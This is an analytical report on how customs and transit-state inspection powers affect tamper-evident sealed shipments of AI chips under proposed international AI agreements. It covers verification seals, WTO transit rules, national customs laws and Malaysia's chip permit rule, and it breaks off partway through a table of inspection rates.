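# Customs Inspection and Transit-State Access to Sealed AI Chip Shipments

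## What is a sealed AI chip shipment, and what does it lose if it is opened?

AI chips are processors specialised for training or running artificial intelligence models. Several research groups have proposed international agreements that would restrain the most dangerous AI development by tracking how many of these chips exist, who holds them and which buildings they run in. A verification body (the organisation or group of states that checks compliance) would have to follow chips from the factory to a monitored data centre, often across several borders. A sealed AI chip shipment makes this journey in a closed container, with a seal that the verification body can examine on arrival to see whether anyone has opened it. Customs services along the route can lawfully open containers. If one does, the seal is broken for an innocent reason, but the verification body can no longer use it to tell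 whether the chips inside are the ones it checked at the start.

### The chips and how they travel

Before most AI chips ship, the manufacturer packages the processor with fast memory in a unit called an accelerator, which goes onto a circuit board. Server builders such as Dell and Super Micro fit the boards into servers, and servers fill racks about the size of a wardrobe. A shipment can therefore be a carton of loose accelerators, a pallet of servers or a crated rack. The H100, an AI chip from the American designer Nvidia, often sits eight to a server, and Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a rack that holds 72 newer processors. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), some customers buy from the chip designer, some from a server builder, and others from small resellers that work with a few large distributors. Each resale can add another journey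 and border crossing.

Even small shipments matter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty that would require monitoring of any cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to the paper, and three eight-chip H100 servers would exceed the threshold. The draft also prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which 16 H100s would need about two years to perform. By the same arithmetic, a hundred eight-chip servers, if well networked, would need about two weeks.

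Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect tracking chips to be more reliable than looking for forbidden data centres. Developers can spread a training run over many sites, and a hidden data centre may be hard to detect, whereas the chips come from a narrow supply chain that is well suited to monitoring. *The Closing Window* (2026) likewise treats the small number of sources as an asset that governments should preserve. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare in *How to Catch a GPU* include a registry of chip locations. They judge that tracking can keep new chips inside a monitored system, but that acquiring chips outside it, for example during transport, becomes easier as the number needed for a violation falls. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility and sets aside legal and sovereignty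 frictions, a category that includes customs powers.

A promising tracking method also stops working during transport. An installed chip can help verify its location by answering a cryptographic challenge from a server at a known place, since the delay in its answer limits how far away it can be. A chip in a crate has no power or network connection, so diversion in transit would go undetected, as Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on chip trafficking, describes recent American prosecutions, including that of a Californian server dealer arrested in October 2026 for allegedly routing more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. In each case, investigators reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records months or years later, which is too slow for an agreement meant to prevent a training run that might take two weeks.

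### Two proposals for custody

The draft by Scher and colleagues would control each transfer of AI chips individually. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with a Coalition Technical Body to handle verification. Under Article V, paragraph 6, a party must give this body at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer, domestic or international. The transfer may not proceed until the body approves it, and inspectors must have the opportunity to observe. For international transfers, the sending and receiving parties coordinate with the body on "routing, custody, and receipt". Only emergency transfers for safety or security reasons don't need prior approval, and the body verifies those afterwards.

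Paragraph 6 does not mention transit states, and Articles II to VII, which contain the draft's definitions and main rules on chips, make no provision for them. Article V gives inspectors access to "transport hubs", but in a paragraph about how each party collects the chips on its own territory. Article VI presumes approval for transfers between parties and denial for transfers to non-parties, but does not specify which presumption applies when a shipment between two parties changes aircraft in a non-party country.

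Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose a looser approach in which a verifier would check the locations and owners of random samples of chips, from manufacture to destruction. The verifier would use inspections, and perhaps video cameras and hard-to-fake identifiers, to make sure nobody assembles large quantities of chips into an undeclared cluster. Users of small quantities might be exempt. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how this kind of check could work at a data centre or storage site, with inspectors choosing identifiers at random from the facility's list and the operator having to produce the matching chips.

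Sampling suits the problem because a large violation needs many chips. If 1 percent of the chips on a register are missing, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. Sampling should still work if customs officers open some containers in transit, because inspectors can look for a sample of the chips at the destination. This is an inference, as the proposal does not discuss broken seals. An unexplained opening is a more serious problem under Article V, because the technical body has approved each transfer separately and the opening is a defect in a transfer it approved.

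Neither paragraph 6 nor the sampling proposal prescribes a seal for the journey, but a seal is the obvious instrument. One team of inspectors watches the loading, another watches the unloading, and a seal covers the days or weeks in between at far less cost than an escort. The model comes from nuclear inspection. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes the International Atomic Energy Agency's tamper-evident seals as the most significant precedent for detailed hardware inspection, and the agency has more than 23,000 seals in place at nuclear facilities.

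### What a seal shows

An intact seal shows that nobody has opened the closure it secures since the seal went on, provided an examiner can confirm that it is the original. It does not show what the container held when it was sealed, so someone has to count and identify the chips before the doors close. It also does not cover the walls and floor, which must offer no other way in. Nor does it record where the container has been. The seal provides no evidence until a competent person examines it at the destination.

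A seal also cannot show why someone opened the container, because a seal cut by a customs officer looks the same as one cut by a thief. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines tamper indication as evidence of any "unauthorized or undeclared attempt" to access its equipment or to compromise a containment. A customs officer who cuts a seal under national law has authority to do so, though not from the verification body, and may well declare it.

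A sealed shipment can lose continuity of knowledge when it is opened, even if its chain of custody stays intact. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes chain of custody as a paper trail of who has responsibility for a chip, with the latest holder answerable if the chip is diverted. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early proposal for monitoring AI training, the trail runs until the chip reaches its final owner and its identifier enters a shared directory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares such a registry to the accounts that states keep of nuclear material. Continuity of knowledge is a stronger condition that requires unbroken assurance that an item is still the one last verified and that nobody has altered or swapped it. If a customs office signs for a container at nine, opens it, and signs it back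 to the carrier at noon, continuity of knowledge ends at nine even though the paper trail records every handover.

The main benefit of continuity is that inspectors don't have to check the contents again. The IAEA gives the example of a heavy container of spent nuclear fuel. If inspectors place a seal between the container and an immovable object, they don't need to lift the container to examine its underside as long as the seal holds. For chips, an intact seal on the door would spare inspectors from unpacking and testing every server at the destination.

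### How a customs seal differs

Customs services also seal containers, and their physical requirements are much like those an arms inspector would set. The World Customs Organization's *Specific Annex E* (2008), part of the main international convention on customs procedures, requires customs seals to be strong, hard to copy and impossible to remove without leaving traces. Containers must have no concealed spaces and must show visible signs if anyone removes or adds goods.

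However, the purposes differ, and so do the rules on who may break the seal. A customs seal protects duties and border controls. The same annex requires every space that could hold goods to be readily accessible for customs inspection. It recommends that customs services accept one another's seals, except where a seal is insufficient or insecure, or where the officers decide to examine the goods, which is the case that worries a verification body. The seals also vary because national customs authorities decide the details of their design, according to a note by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE, 2004).

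When an officer cuts a customs seal, looks inside and fits a new one, the customs system loses very little, because the seal is there to serve customs officers and the next customs office can rely on the replacement. A verification seal, by contrast, is valuable because it lets the verification body itself know that the container stayed shut. A customs officer's replacement seal can only show that the container has stayed shut since the officer finished.

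Whether officers want to inspect goods also depends on why the goods are in their territory. Imported goods enter the country for use or sale there, and customs must classify them and collect any duty. Goods in transit cross the territory under customs control on the way to another state, as when a container lands at a port and continues by road to a landlocked neighbour. In transshipment, goods move from an arriving ship or aircraft to a departing one within the area of a single customs office. Transit and transshipment goods owe no duty if the carrier meets customs' conditions, so officers have little revenue reason to open them. They may still want to check for contraband, security risks or strategic goods (arms and items with both civilian and military uses) that need a licence. The country of import will normally expect the chips and have agreed to their arrival, whereas a transit state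 may know of the shipment only from the carrier's paperwork.

### An inspection, step by step

A border inspection usually escalates, and each step leaves the verification body with a different amount of assurance.

Officers first check the bill of lading or air waybill, the invoice and any licence. The container stays shut, so this check does not weaken the assurance that no one has tampered with the chips. It may even help, because it can produce a dated official record that the consignment was where it should have been. The shipment does lose some secrecy, because the papers describe the contents and name the parties.

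An officer next checks the seal, comparing its number with the papers and looking for damage. Continuity of knowledge still holds after this check. The World Customs Organization recommends that customs offices record the results of such checks on the transit document, which a verification body could later compare with its own log. The risk at this step is that an officer who finds an unfamiliar device on the door, with no customs marking, may take it as grounds for a closer look.

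Officers may then scan the container with X-rays or gamma rays. Nobody gains access to the chips, so the seal stays intact and the assurance still holds, although the customs service now has an image of the load. Rival powers have accepted this compromise before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh and in some cases X-ray vehicles leaving a missile plant, but could not go inside the trucks. However, a scan may not answer the officer's question. An image can show whether a crate holds servers or something else, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to tell a chip's function and capabilities from its outward characteristics. An officer who needs to know whether the chips require a licence will probably want to open the container.

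Opening the container doors breaks the seal. If each crate inside carries its own intact verification seal, assurance then rests on the crate seals instead. If a representative of the verification body attends (a joint opening), observation can replace the seal. Nuclear inspectors already work this way in what the IAEA calls continuous inspection, maintaining continuity of knowledge by witnessing key operations and recording data. With neither inner seals nor a witness, the verification body has only the customs service's account of what happened.

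If officers go on to unpack the crates, they have access to the chips themselves. Unless a witness was present, the original verification no longer provides any physical assurance. Inspectors still have the list of identifiers, which they will need because they have to repeat the verification from the start at the destination.

### What unobserved access costs

Someone alone with the chips could remove, replace or alter some of them, and some of these changes are harder to discover afterwards than others. A count reveals missing chips, but substitution is harder to detect because labels can be faked. In a 2026 American indictment, prosecutors allege that three men linked to Super Micro staged non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for machines already smuggled to China. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check that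 equipment works, and they rate cryptographic proof of identity from a powered-on chip above any reading of serial numbers.

Alteration is the hardest to rule out because an altered chip can be present, genuine and in working order. This matters most if the agreement relies on monitoring functions inside the chip, which need protection against tampering. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted a chip's private key could fake its location. Inspectors also cannot simply trust that the chip's own defences have held, since Baker and colleagues call the track record of hardware security features "mixed at best". Re-verification after an opening can therefore restore confidence in the count almost completely and in the chips' identities fairly well, but it gives much weaker assurance that nobody has interfered with the hardware. This also matters to the buyer, who has no easy way to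 rule out a hidden device in a server that a foreign service has handled unobserved.

Lawful openings also give smugglers an excuse for a broken seal. In a hypothetical year, 1,000 sealed consignments cross borders, customs officers open 20 of them, and a smuggler diverts chips from one other. The verification body finds 21 broken seals, 20 of them innocent. If customs had opened none, the single broken seal would have stood out as suspicious. Instead, the body must investigate all 21 or accept "customs opened it" as an explanation and risk accepting it from the smuggler.

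The customs service has good reason to insist on being able to look inside. Otherwise it has only other people's word for what the container holds, and traffickers would most like to use a type of box that officers never open. A single seal on the door cannot meet both this need and the verification body's need to know that nobody has looked inside.

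## When may a state open a container that is only passing through?

A state may open almost any container inside its territory unless it has promised not to. This power comes from territorial jurisdiction, a state's authority to make and enforce law over everything within its borders, including goods in transit. States have made many promises about such goods, but most concern cost, delay and discrimination, and none of the general ones forbids customs officers to look inside a container.

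### Passing by and stopping

A ship passing through a state's waters has far more protection from inspection than one that docks. Under the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, foreign ships have a right of innocent passage through the territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from the coast. The coastal state should not board a passing ship to investigate a crime committed during the passage, except in cases such as drug trafficking or a crime whose consequences reach the coastal state. If the crime was committed before the ship entered the territorial sea, and the ship is sailing between foreign ports without entering internal waters, the coastal state may not take any steps on board, apart from some environmental and fisheries cases. A false export declaration at the port of loading would normally count as such an earlier crime. States bordering straits used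 for international navigation, such as the Strait of Malacca, may not suspend passage through them.

Ports are internal waters, so this protection ends when the ship docks. Customs officers may then board it and examine the cargo, including containers that will leave on the same ship. Even a six-hour stop to load other cargo lets them inspect a crate of chips that they practically could not inspect while the ship was sailing past the coast.

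Aircraft have no right of innocent passage. The 1944 Chicago Convention, the basic treaty on civil aviation, recognises each state's complete sovereignty over its airspace, and a scheduled cargo flight needs permission to cross it. A state cannot inspect cargo in flight, but Article 35 prohibits carrying munitions over a state without its permission and lets the state restrict other cargo for reasons of public order and safety. A government could therefore require permission for chips that only fly over it. Once the aircraft lands, even to refuel, Article 16 allows the authorities to search it, provided they do so "without unreasonable delay". Bad weather or a technical fault can also force a landing in a state where no stop was planned.

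### Freedom of transit in trade law

The broadest limit on customs services is Article V of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which binds all members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO's *Article V Freedom of Transit* gives the text and its drafting history. Goods are in transit if crossing a territory is only part of a journey that begins and ends outside it. They keep this status when moved to another vehicle, stored in a warehouse or split into smaller consignments. Article V also covers air cargo, but not the operation of the aircraft.

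During the negotiations, delegates disagreed about whether the definition covered goods sent to a country under customs control without a final destination, and they dropped the matter. Chips that a distributor ships to a regional hub before finding a buyer might therefore fall outside Article V. A transfer that a verification body has approved would not have this problem, because it has a named recipient from the start.

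For goods that qualify, paragraph 2 guarantees passage by the most convenient international routes and forbids distinctions based on origin, destination or ownership. Paragraph 3 lets customs require the goods to be entered at a custom house, but bars "unnecessary delays or restrictions" unless the traffic has failed to comply with customs law. Paragraph 4 requires regulations to be reasonable.

An inspection always causes some delay, so a complaint under paragraph 3 would depend on whether the delay was necessary. An officer who had a specific doubt about the cargo could nearly always justify it. A policy of opening every chip shipment would be easier to challenge, especially if comparable electronics from other origins passed through unopened.

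Article V could also complicate an exemption for sealed chips. Paragraph 5 requires a state to treat transit traffic to or from any WTO member no less favourably than traffic to or from any other country. If customs agreed to leave containers shut only when they travelled between parties to an AI agreement, a country outside the agreement with similar cargo might object. At the Havana conference of 1947–48, delegates accepted that neighbouring countries could make their own transit agreements if these did not prejudice other members. That suggests a special procedure is possible, but its drafters would need a reason for it other than who owns the chips.

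The WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since 2017, has more detailed rules on transit. UNCTAD's *Getting Down to Business*, a guide by the UN's trade and development body, describes the agreement's transit article, *Article 11*, as going "much further" than the GATT. Under paragraph 6, customs controls on transit traffic may not be more burdensome than necessary to identify the goods and ensure transit requirements are met. Paragraph 7 bars unnecessary delays once customs has authorised the goods to proceed. Customs may require an escort only where the risk is high or financial guarantees cannot secure compliance.

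For ordinary goods, paragraph 6 is probably the strongest argument for leaving a seal alone. If the papers, the seal number and an X-ray image all indicate tractor parts, customs can hardly claim that it must open the container to identify them. But an X-ray may not show whether a server containing AI chips needs a licence, so opening the crate may be the least burdensome way to identify the goods. A licensing rule also adds to the "transit requirements" that customs may enforce, so paragraph 6 allows more inspections when a state regulates chips in transit more closely.

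Article 11 still has some practical uses. Members must accept transit documents before the goods arrive, which would give a verification body a chance to settle doubts while the container is at sea. They must also try to appoint a national transit coordinator to answer other members' enquiries, who would be a natural first contact when a shipment gets stuck.

### Customs conventions and air cargo

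The revised Kyoto Convention, which also sets the requirements for customs seals, covers how customs services run transit, not whether they may inspect. According to the World Customs Organization (WCO), it has been in force since February 2006, and parties must accept the obligatory rules in its General Annex without reservation. The chapters on transit and transshipment are in a Specific Annex, which parties may choose not to accept. Even for parties that accept it, only the provisions labelled "Standard" are firm obligations. Accepting foreign customs seals, for example, is only a Recommended Practice.

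Several of the transit standards would still help a verification body. Customs at the office of departure must take the steps needed to detect unauthorised interference later. If customs cannot seal a vehicle effectively, its options under World Customs Organization Standard 12 include seals on individual packages, photographs, strict routing and an escort. Customs must let goods be transferred between vehicles without authorisation if nobody breaks or interferes with a customs seal. A shipper with approved status can apply its own seals for customs purposes if they are as secure as official ones and traceable to the person who fitted them. A single seal could then, in principle, satisfy both customs and the verification body, though customs would keep its right to break it.

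For transshipment, Standard 7 requires customs, where it considers this necessary, to ensure that officers can identify the goods again on departure and readily detect interference. A Recommended Practice adds that customs should not refuse transshipment solely because of the goods' origin or destination. Neither provision bars customs from opening a container, and an officer could satisfy Standard 7 by opening one, listing its contents and resealing it.

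The General Annex limits customs control to what is needed to enforce customs law, calls for risk management in choosing what to examine, and requires customs to grant a declarant's request to attend an examination unless there are exceptional circumstances. For a sealed chip shipment, the right to attend may matter more than all the rules on delay, because a witness can preserve continuity of knowledge after customs removes the seal.

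The convention also does not override national prohibitions. Under Article 3 of the original 1973 text (reproduced in Latvijas Vēstnesis, Latvia's official gazette), the convention's provisions "shall not preclude" prohibitions or restrictions under national legislation. The revised convention has an equivalent clause. A state can therefore ban or license the transit of AI chips without breaching the convention.

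Air cargo gets little extra protection. Under Annex 9 to the Chicago Convention, on facilitation, authorities should select goods for examination by risk and use modern screening techniques where practicable. These measures reduce the number of openings but don't give a carrier grounds to refuse one.

### How wide is the security exception?

Blocking, rerouting or confiscating a shipment is harder to reconcile with freedom of transit than a short inspection is. A state that takes any of those three steps may need to invoke the security exception in Article XXI of the GATT, which also applies to the Trade Facilitation Agreement. The drafters considered transit when they wrote the exceptions. At the London negotiations in 1946, someone suggested that a state should be able to divert transit traffic in a famine, and the rapporteurs replied that the draft exceptions already gave "ample protection"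 for humanitarian and security cases.

Article XXI lets a state take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in three circumstances: when the action concerns nuclear materials, when it concerns traffic in arms or in other goods carried "directly or indirectly" to supply a military establishment, and in time of war or "other emergency in international relations". Separate clauses protect action under the United Nations Charter and let a state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to those interests.

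*International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) notes that no panel had interpreted the article until a dispute between Ukraine and Russia. According to the panel report (WTO, 2019), from January 2016 Russia barred Ukrainian road and rail cargo bound for Kazakhstan from crossing the Ukrainian–Russian border. The cargo had to go through Belarus, and its identification seals and registration cards were checked at designated points when it entered and left Russia. From July 2016, Russia banned the transit of some categories of goods. Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan could request exceptions, but according to Ukraine, Russia had never granted one.

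Russia argued that the panel could not review its invocation of Article XXI because each state judges its own security. The panel disagreed, in reasoning that Weiler and colleagues reproduce. A panel decides objectively whether there was an emergency, meaning armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. The state defines its own essential security interests, but must do so in good faith. The panel then asks only whether the measures are so remote from the emergency that the state could not plausibly have adopted them to protect those interests. If the measures are not that remote, the state alone decides whether they were necessary.

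Russia won on every measure at issue, although the panel called its vague description of its interests "minimally satisfactory". That description was enough because the conflict with Ukraine was close to the core of what the exception covers. A state that relies on something further from armed conflict has to describe its interests more specifically. In 2022, WTO panels rejected an American attempt to justify steel and aluminium tariffs under the same clause because they found no emergency that was grave enough.

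A state that stopped AI chips during a diplomatic quarrel could therefore lose before a panel. General technological rivalry may not amount to an emergency, and the state would have to explain what it feared from the particular consignment. But it might not need an emergency if the chips were going to a data centre that sold computing to a defence ministry. It could then argue, even in peacetime, that the clause on indirectly supplying a military establishment applied. No panel has decided how far "indirectly" reaches in a case about chips.

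The WTO also works too slowly to stop a state from breaking a seal. Ukraine requested consultations in September 2016, and the panel reported in April 2019. WTO remedies generally require a state to change its measure and do not compensate for past harm. Trade law may discourage a long-running policy of obstructing chip shipments, but it offers almost no help to a verification body whose container has already been opened.

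### What national laws allow

National statutes decide what an officer can do. Singapore's *Customs Act 1960*, in the version in force from November 2022, gives officers several overlapping powers. Under section 108, a proper officer of customs may, without any suspicion, examine goods in the course of being imported or exported and open "any package or receptacle". Section 104 lets officers search a ship or aircraft, examine all goods on board, and open a locked box if someone withholds the key. This power covers cargo that remains on a ship, even though a carrier might argue that such cargo is not being imported or exported. Under section 105, senior officers may search vessels, aircraft, wharves and free trade zones as if they held a warrant, so customs can still reach goods that a free trade zone relieves of duty.

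The Act gives travellers a right to be present when officers search their baggage, but section 108 gives no such right to the owner of commercial cargo. An officer needs reasonable cause to suspect an offence or a breach of a permit condition to seize goods. The officer must then give the owner written notice, unless the owner is unknown or was represented at the seizure. If there is no prosecution and nobody claims the goods within a month, they are forfeited. Only a person asserting ownership can make a claim, so a verification body would have to rely on the chips' owner to claim them in time.

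One of the Act's rules of evidence might let officers leave most of a consignment sealed. After seizing goods, they need to open and test only the proportion they think fit, and the court presumes that similar unopened packages have the same contents. Malaysian customs law sets a figure: opening 5 percent of each description of package is enough. If 40 crates of servers each had their own verification seal, Malaysian officers could open two and leave the other 38 sealed. However, these rules only set what is enough for a court, and do not stop officers from opening more.

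Other jurisdictions give customs officers similar powers. Section 1581 of title 19 of the US Code allows officers to board vessels and vehicles and examine any package or cargo on them, and US courts do not require a warrant or suspicion for routine searches of goods at the border. The EU's Union Customs Code of 2013 lets national customs services carry out any controls they consider necessary and require the unloading and unpacking of goods at any time. China's Customs Law expressly allows officers to examine transit and transshipment goods whenever they think it necessary. Hong Kong's powers come mainly from its Import and Export Ordinance, and those of the United Arab Emirates from the common customs law of the Gulf states.

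The second half of the comparison concerns strategic goods. Here the states disagree more, particularly about cargo that never leaves the ship or aircraft.

| Jurisdiction | Who may open transit cargo, and on what ground (law as of 2025) | Must the owner be present? | Licence for strategic goods in transit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Customs and Border Protection; no suspicion needed at the border | No | Export rules apply to items crossing the country; the item and destination decide whether a licence or an exception is needed |
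| European Union | National customs services; random checks allowed | No, but the declarant has a right to attend or send a representative | No general licence; a member state may require one, or prohibit the transit, if it suspects a dangerous end use |
| Hong Kong | Customs and Excise Department, to enforce import and export controls | No | Needed for listed goods in transshipment; for cargo that stays aboard, only for a more sensitive list or a suspected weapons use |
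| Singapore | Customs officers; no suspicion needed to examine, reasonable suspicion needed to seize | No | Needed for specified categories and for suspected weapons uses |
| Malaysia | Customs officers, and officers enforcing the strategic trade law | No | Needed for listed items; advance notice, and a permit if required, for advanced AI chips |
| United Arab Emirates | Customs officers, who may examine all or part of a consignment | As a rule, though officers may proceed without an owner who fails to attend if they suspect prohibited goods | Needed for controlled items |
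| China | Customs officers, when they consider it necessary | The trader normally attends, but officers may open goods without the trader | Export control law extends to controlled items in transit and transshipment |

Hong Kong has enforced its rule for cargo that stays aboard. Customs there relied on licensing when it seized Singapore's Terrex armoured vehicles from a ship in 2016. The EU is much less strict. Article 7 of its 2021 Dual-Use Regulation leaves most transit free unless an authority has grounds to suspect a use connected with, for example, weapons of mass destruction or the military of an embargoed country.

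Any right to attend an examination belongs to the declarant, owner or consignee, so a verification body does not have one. Its inspector could attend an EU examination as the declarant's representative, but would then be acting for a company whose compliance is in question. Customs would also have to give enough notice for the inspector to travel to the port.

### Malaysia's permit rule for AI chips

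Malaysia has gone furthest in naming AI chips as a reason to control transit. Its Strategic Trade Act 2010 covers export, transit, transshipment and brokering of strategic items. On 14 July 2025, the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) issued a directive under section 12 of the Act, extending controls to chips not on its ordinary list. Section 12 is a catch-all provision for unlisted goods that a trader knows or has reason to suspect will be put to a dangerous use. The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* (2025), links the directive to concern that traders were using Malaysia as a transshipment hub to get around American export controls.

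The ministry has described the obligation in two ways. MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) announced that all exports, transshipments and transits of high-performance American chips are "subject to a Strategic Trade Permit". MITI's later *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* (2025) sets out a notification procedure. A trader emails an assessment form at least 30 days before the movement, and a secretariat in the ministry tells the trader whether a permit is required. The guideline also defines the chips by performance, regardless of origin. A cautious shipper would file the form for any chip above the thresholds.

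The main threshold is a "total processing performance" of 4,800. A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each input. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion eight-bit operations per second, which gives a score of about 15,800, more than three times the threshold. A chip with a lower score can also qualify if it has enough performance per square millimetre. The rule also covers computers and assemblies that contain a qualifying chip, including servers.

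On the form, the trader gives the chip model and quantity, the end user, the ports of loading and discharge, the final destination, the carrier and, if available, the air waybill number. MITI requires the form even if the trader cannot tell whether the product meets the specification, and applies the directive in free industrial and free commercial zones. A company that fails to comply faces a fine of up to 20 million ringgit if it acted knowingly and up to 10 million if it did not. Companies with an approved internal compliance programme may apply for a permit covering several shipments, but MITI decides case by case.

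This procedure does not fit the timetable in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which requires 14 days' notice of a transfer. A sender who gave only that much notice would miss Malaysia's deadline by 16 days. An emergency transfer, which the draft allows without prior approval, would breach Malaysia's rules if it changed aircraft in Kuala Lumpur. Officers may also want to compare the model and quantity declared on the form with the crates' contents, and reading a processor's markings can mean opening both the crate and the server.

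Malaysia's enforcement rules favour the state. The clause headings of its *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* include forfeiture of items without a prosecution, the cost of holding seized items, and a bar on recovering costs or damages arising from a seizure. Malaysia has also prepared a legal defence of its chip rule. It notified the rule to the WTO in July 2026 as a current licensing requirement for exports, and the WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026) lists as its justifications the GATT exceptions for health and for security, and Security Council Resolution 1540, which deals with weapons of mass destruction.

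According to a MITI notice on permit exemptions, Malaysian regulations exempt "any act authorised by or carried out" on behalf of the country's government, as well as acts by foreign armed forces in the course of duty. If Malaysia joined an AI agreement, it might be able to authorise verified transfers under the first exemption without amending the Act. Those transfers would then not need a permit, but customs officers could still open the container under their ordinary powers.

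### Other reasons to open a box

Officers sometimes have a duty to inspect. The United Nations Security Council can impose obligations on all UN members, and these prevail over obligations under other treaties. In 2013, Resolution 2094 required states to inspect cargo going to or from North Korea through their territory if they had credible information that it contained prohibited items. Since Resolution 2270 in 2016, states must inspect all cargo in their territory, including at airports and in free trade zones, if it comes from North Korea, is going there, or involves North Korean brokers or carriers, whether or not they have such information. Resolution 2397 of 2017 prohibits supplying North Korea with goods in the tariff categories that include chips and servers.

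The rules on Iran are less settled. Resolution 1929 of 2010 called on states to inspect cargo to and from Iran if they had reasonable grounds to suspect it contained prohibited items. The resolution lapsed under the 2015 nuclear agreement, and Britain, France and Germany triggered its return in September 2025. Russia and China dispute that it is back in force, so two transit states could disagree about their duties towards the same container.

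A properly documented chip transfer between parties to an AI agreement would fall outside these resolutions. But if a customs service receives intelligence that the papers are false and the chips are going to an embargoed state, a treaty promise not to open the container could not override a binding duty to inspect it. Separately, Resolution 1540 requires all states to maintain appropriate controls on the transit and transshipment of items related to weapons of mass destruction. It does not mention AI chips, but Malaysia's notification shows that a government can cite it when regulating them.

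Air shipments also have to pass aviation security, which looks for explosives. Annex 17 to the Chicago Convention requires states to ensure that cargo has gone through security controls before it is loaded onto a commercial aircraft. If an approved company has screened the cargo and kept it secure, a transfer airport can usually accept it without screening it again. Cargo that shows signs of tampering can lose this exemption. Dense server racks may be hard to read on an X-ray, and a screener who cannot clear an image may need to take swabs from inside the packaging or search by hand. The screener often works for an airline or cargo handler, so a promise by the customs service alone not to open shipments would not cover these searches.

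A competitor could use an intellectual property claim to see inside a sealed container. The WTO's agreement on intellectual property allows states to stop infringing goods in transit but does not require them to. The EU's 2013 regulation on customs enforcement applies to goods under customs supervision and covers trade marks, patents and semiconductor layout designs. Officers who suspect infringement can detain the goods and let the rights holder inspect them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2011, in cases brought by Philips and Nokia, that goods merely crossing the EU do not count as counterfeit or pirated there without evidence that someone intends to sell them in the EU. Later trade mark legislation gave owners of EU marks stronger rights against goods in transit. Chip companies hold thousands of patents, and a rival could file a claim for commercial reasons unrelated to the AI agreement.

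The container's contents and its seal may also fall under controls on encryption and radio equipment. AI servers often include encryption functions, and MITI's chip directive covers several categories of encryption products. An active tracker, which reports its position by mobile network or satellite, is a radio transmitter. States license transmitters, and airlines restrict devices that transmit in flight. WTO members may not apply technical regulations, such as product standards for radio equipment, to goods in transit. That rule probably protects a tracker packed in a box for sale elsewhere. It less clearly protects a tracker operating on a container door, since the state can treat the transmission itself as an unlicensed act on its territory. A passive seal avoids this problem, but it cannot alert anyone when an officer opens the door.

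## How likely is a chip shipment to be inspected on its way?

Customs services are allowed to open almost any container that stops in their territory, but they open only a few. A chip shipment's risk of being opened depends on how often it stops, where it stops, and how closely it resembles the cargo officers are looking for. Customs services don't generally publish opening rates for AI chips, so an estimate has to start from the routes chips take and the rates for other cargo.

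### From the factory to the data centre

TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all of the leading AI processors, most of them in Taiwan. Much of their fast memory comes from South Korea, and most of the packaging happens in Taiwan. TSMC's Arizona plant also makes AI processors, but in 2025 these still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. The finished accelerators go to server factories in Taiwan, Mexico, the United States and Southeast Asia, and the servers then go to data centres around the world.

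Two servers for the same Texan data centre can therefore take very different routes. One flies from Taiwan fully assembled. For the other, a carton of accelerators flies to Mexico, where a contract manufacturer builds the server and trucks it over the border. Some chips cross an ocean more than once. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, from March 2026, describes servers that a manufacturer assembled in the United States, shipped to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered from there to a buyer in Southeast Asia. If the processors were originally from Taiwan, they crossed the Pacific twice before the allegedly illegal leg to China.

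Servers mostly travel by air because they are worth so much for their weight. Malaysian customs valued 30 servers seized in October 2026 at $12.2 million, or about $400,000 each, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). An eight-chip server weighs roughly 130 kilograms, so at an assumed $10 per kilogram, air freight would cost $1,300, about a third of 1 percent of the server's value. Sending it by sea would leave it idle for weeks.

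Cargo planes flying from Taiwan to the United States often refuel in Anchorage, Alaska, where cargo can also change aircraft. Elsewhere, air cargo commonly changes carrier in Hong Kong, Seoul, Singapore, Kuala Lumpur and Dubai. The main ports for transferring sea containers include Singapore, Port Klang in Malaysia, Busan in South Korea and Jebel Ali in the United Arab Emirates. Trade statistics normally record where goods came from and where they went, but not the airport where they changed planes, so it is hard to measure how many AI chips pass through each hub.

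### How many containers do officers scan or open?

Most published inspection rates are for scans, which leave the container sealed. The American figures in the table come from the Congressional Research Service's *Non-Intrusive Inspection Equipment to Counter Illicit Drug Flows* (2025). The Malaysian figure comes from a customs statement in The Star's *Customs achieves 100% scanning of inbound containers at West Port last year* (2025). The last row comes from the European Union's *EU, WCO and UNODC launch joint action* (2026), which has no separate figure for Europe.

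| Cargo | Share scanned | Share opened |
|---|---|---|
| Sea containers arriving in the United States, fiscal year 2024 | About 2% | No figure |
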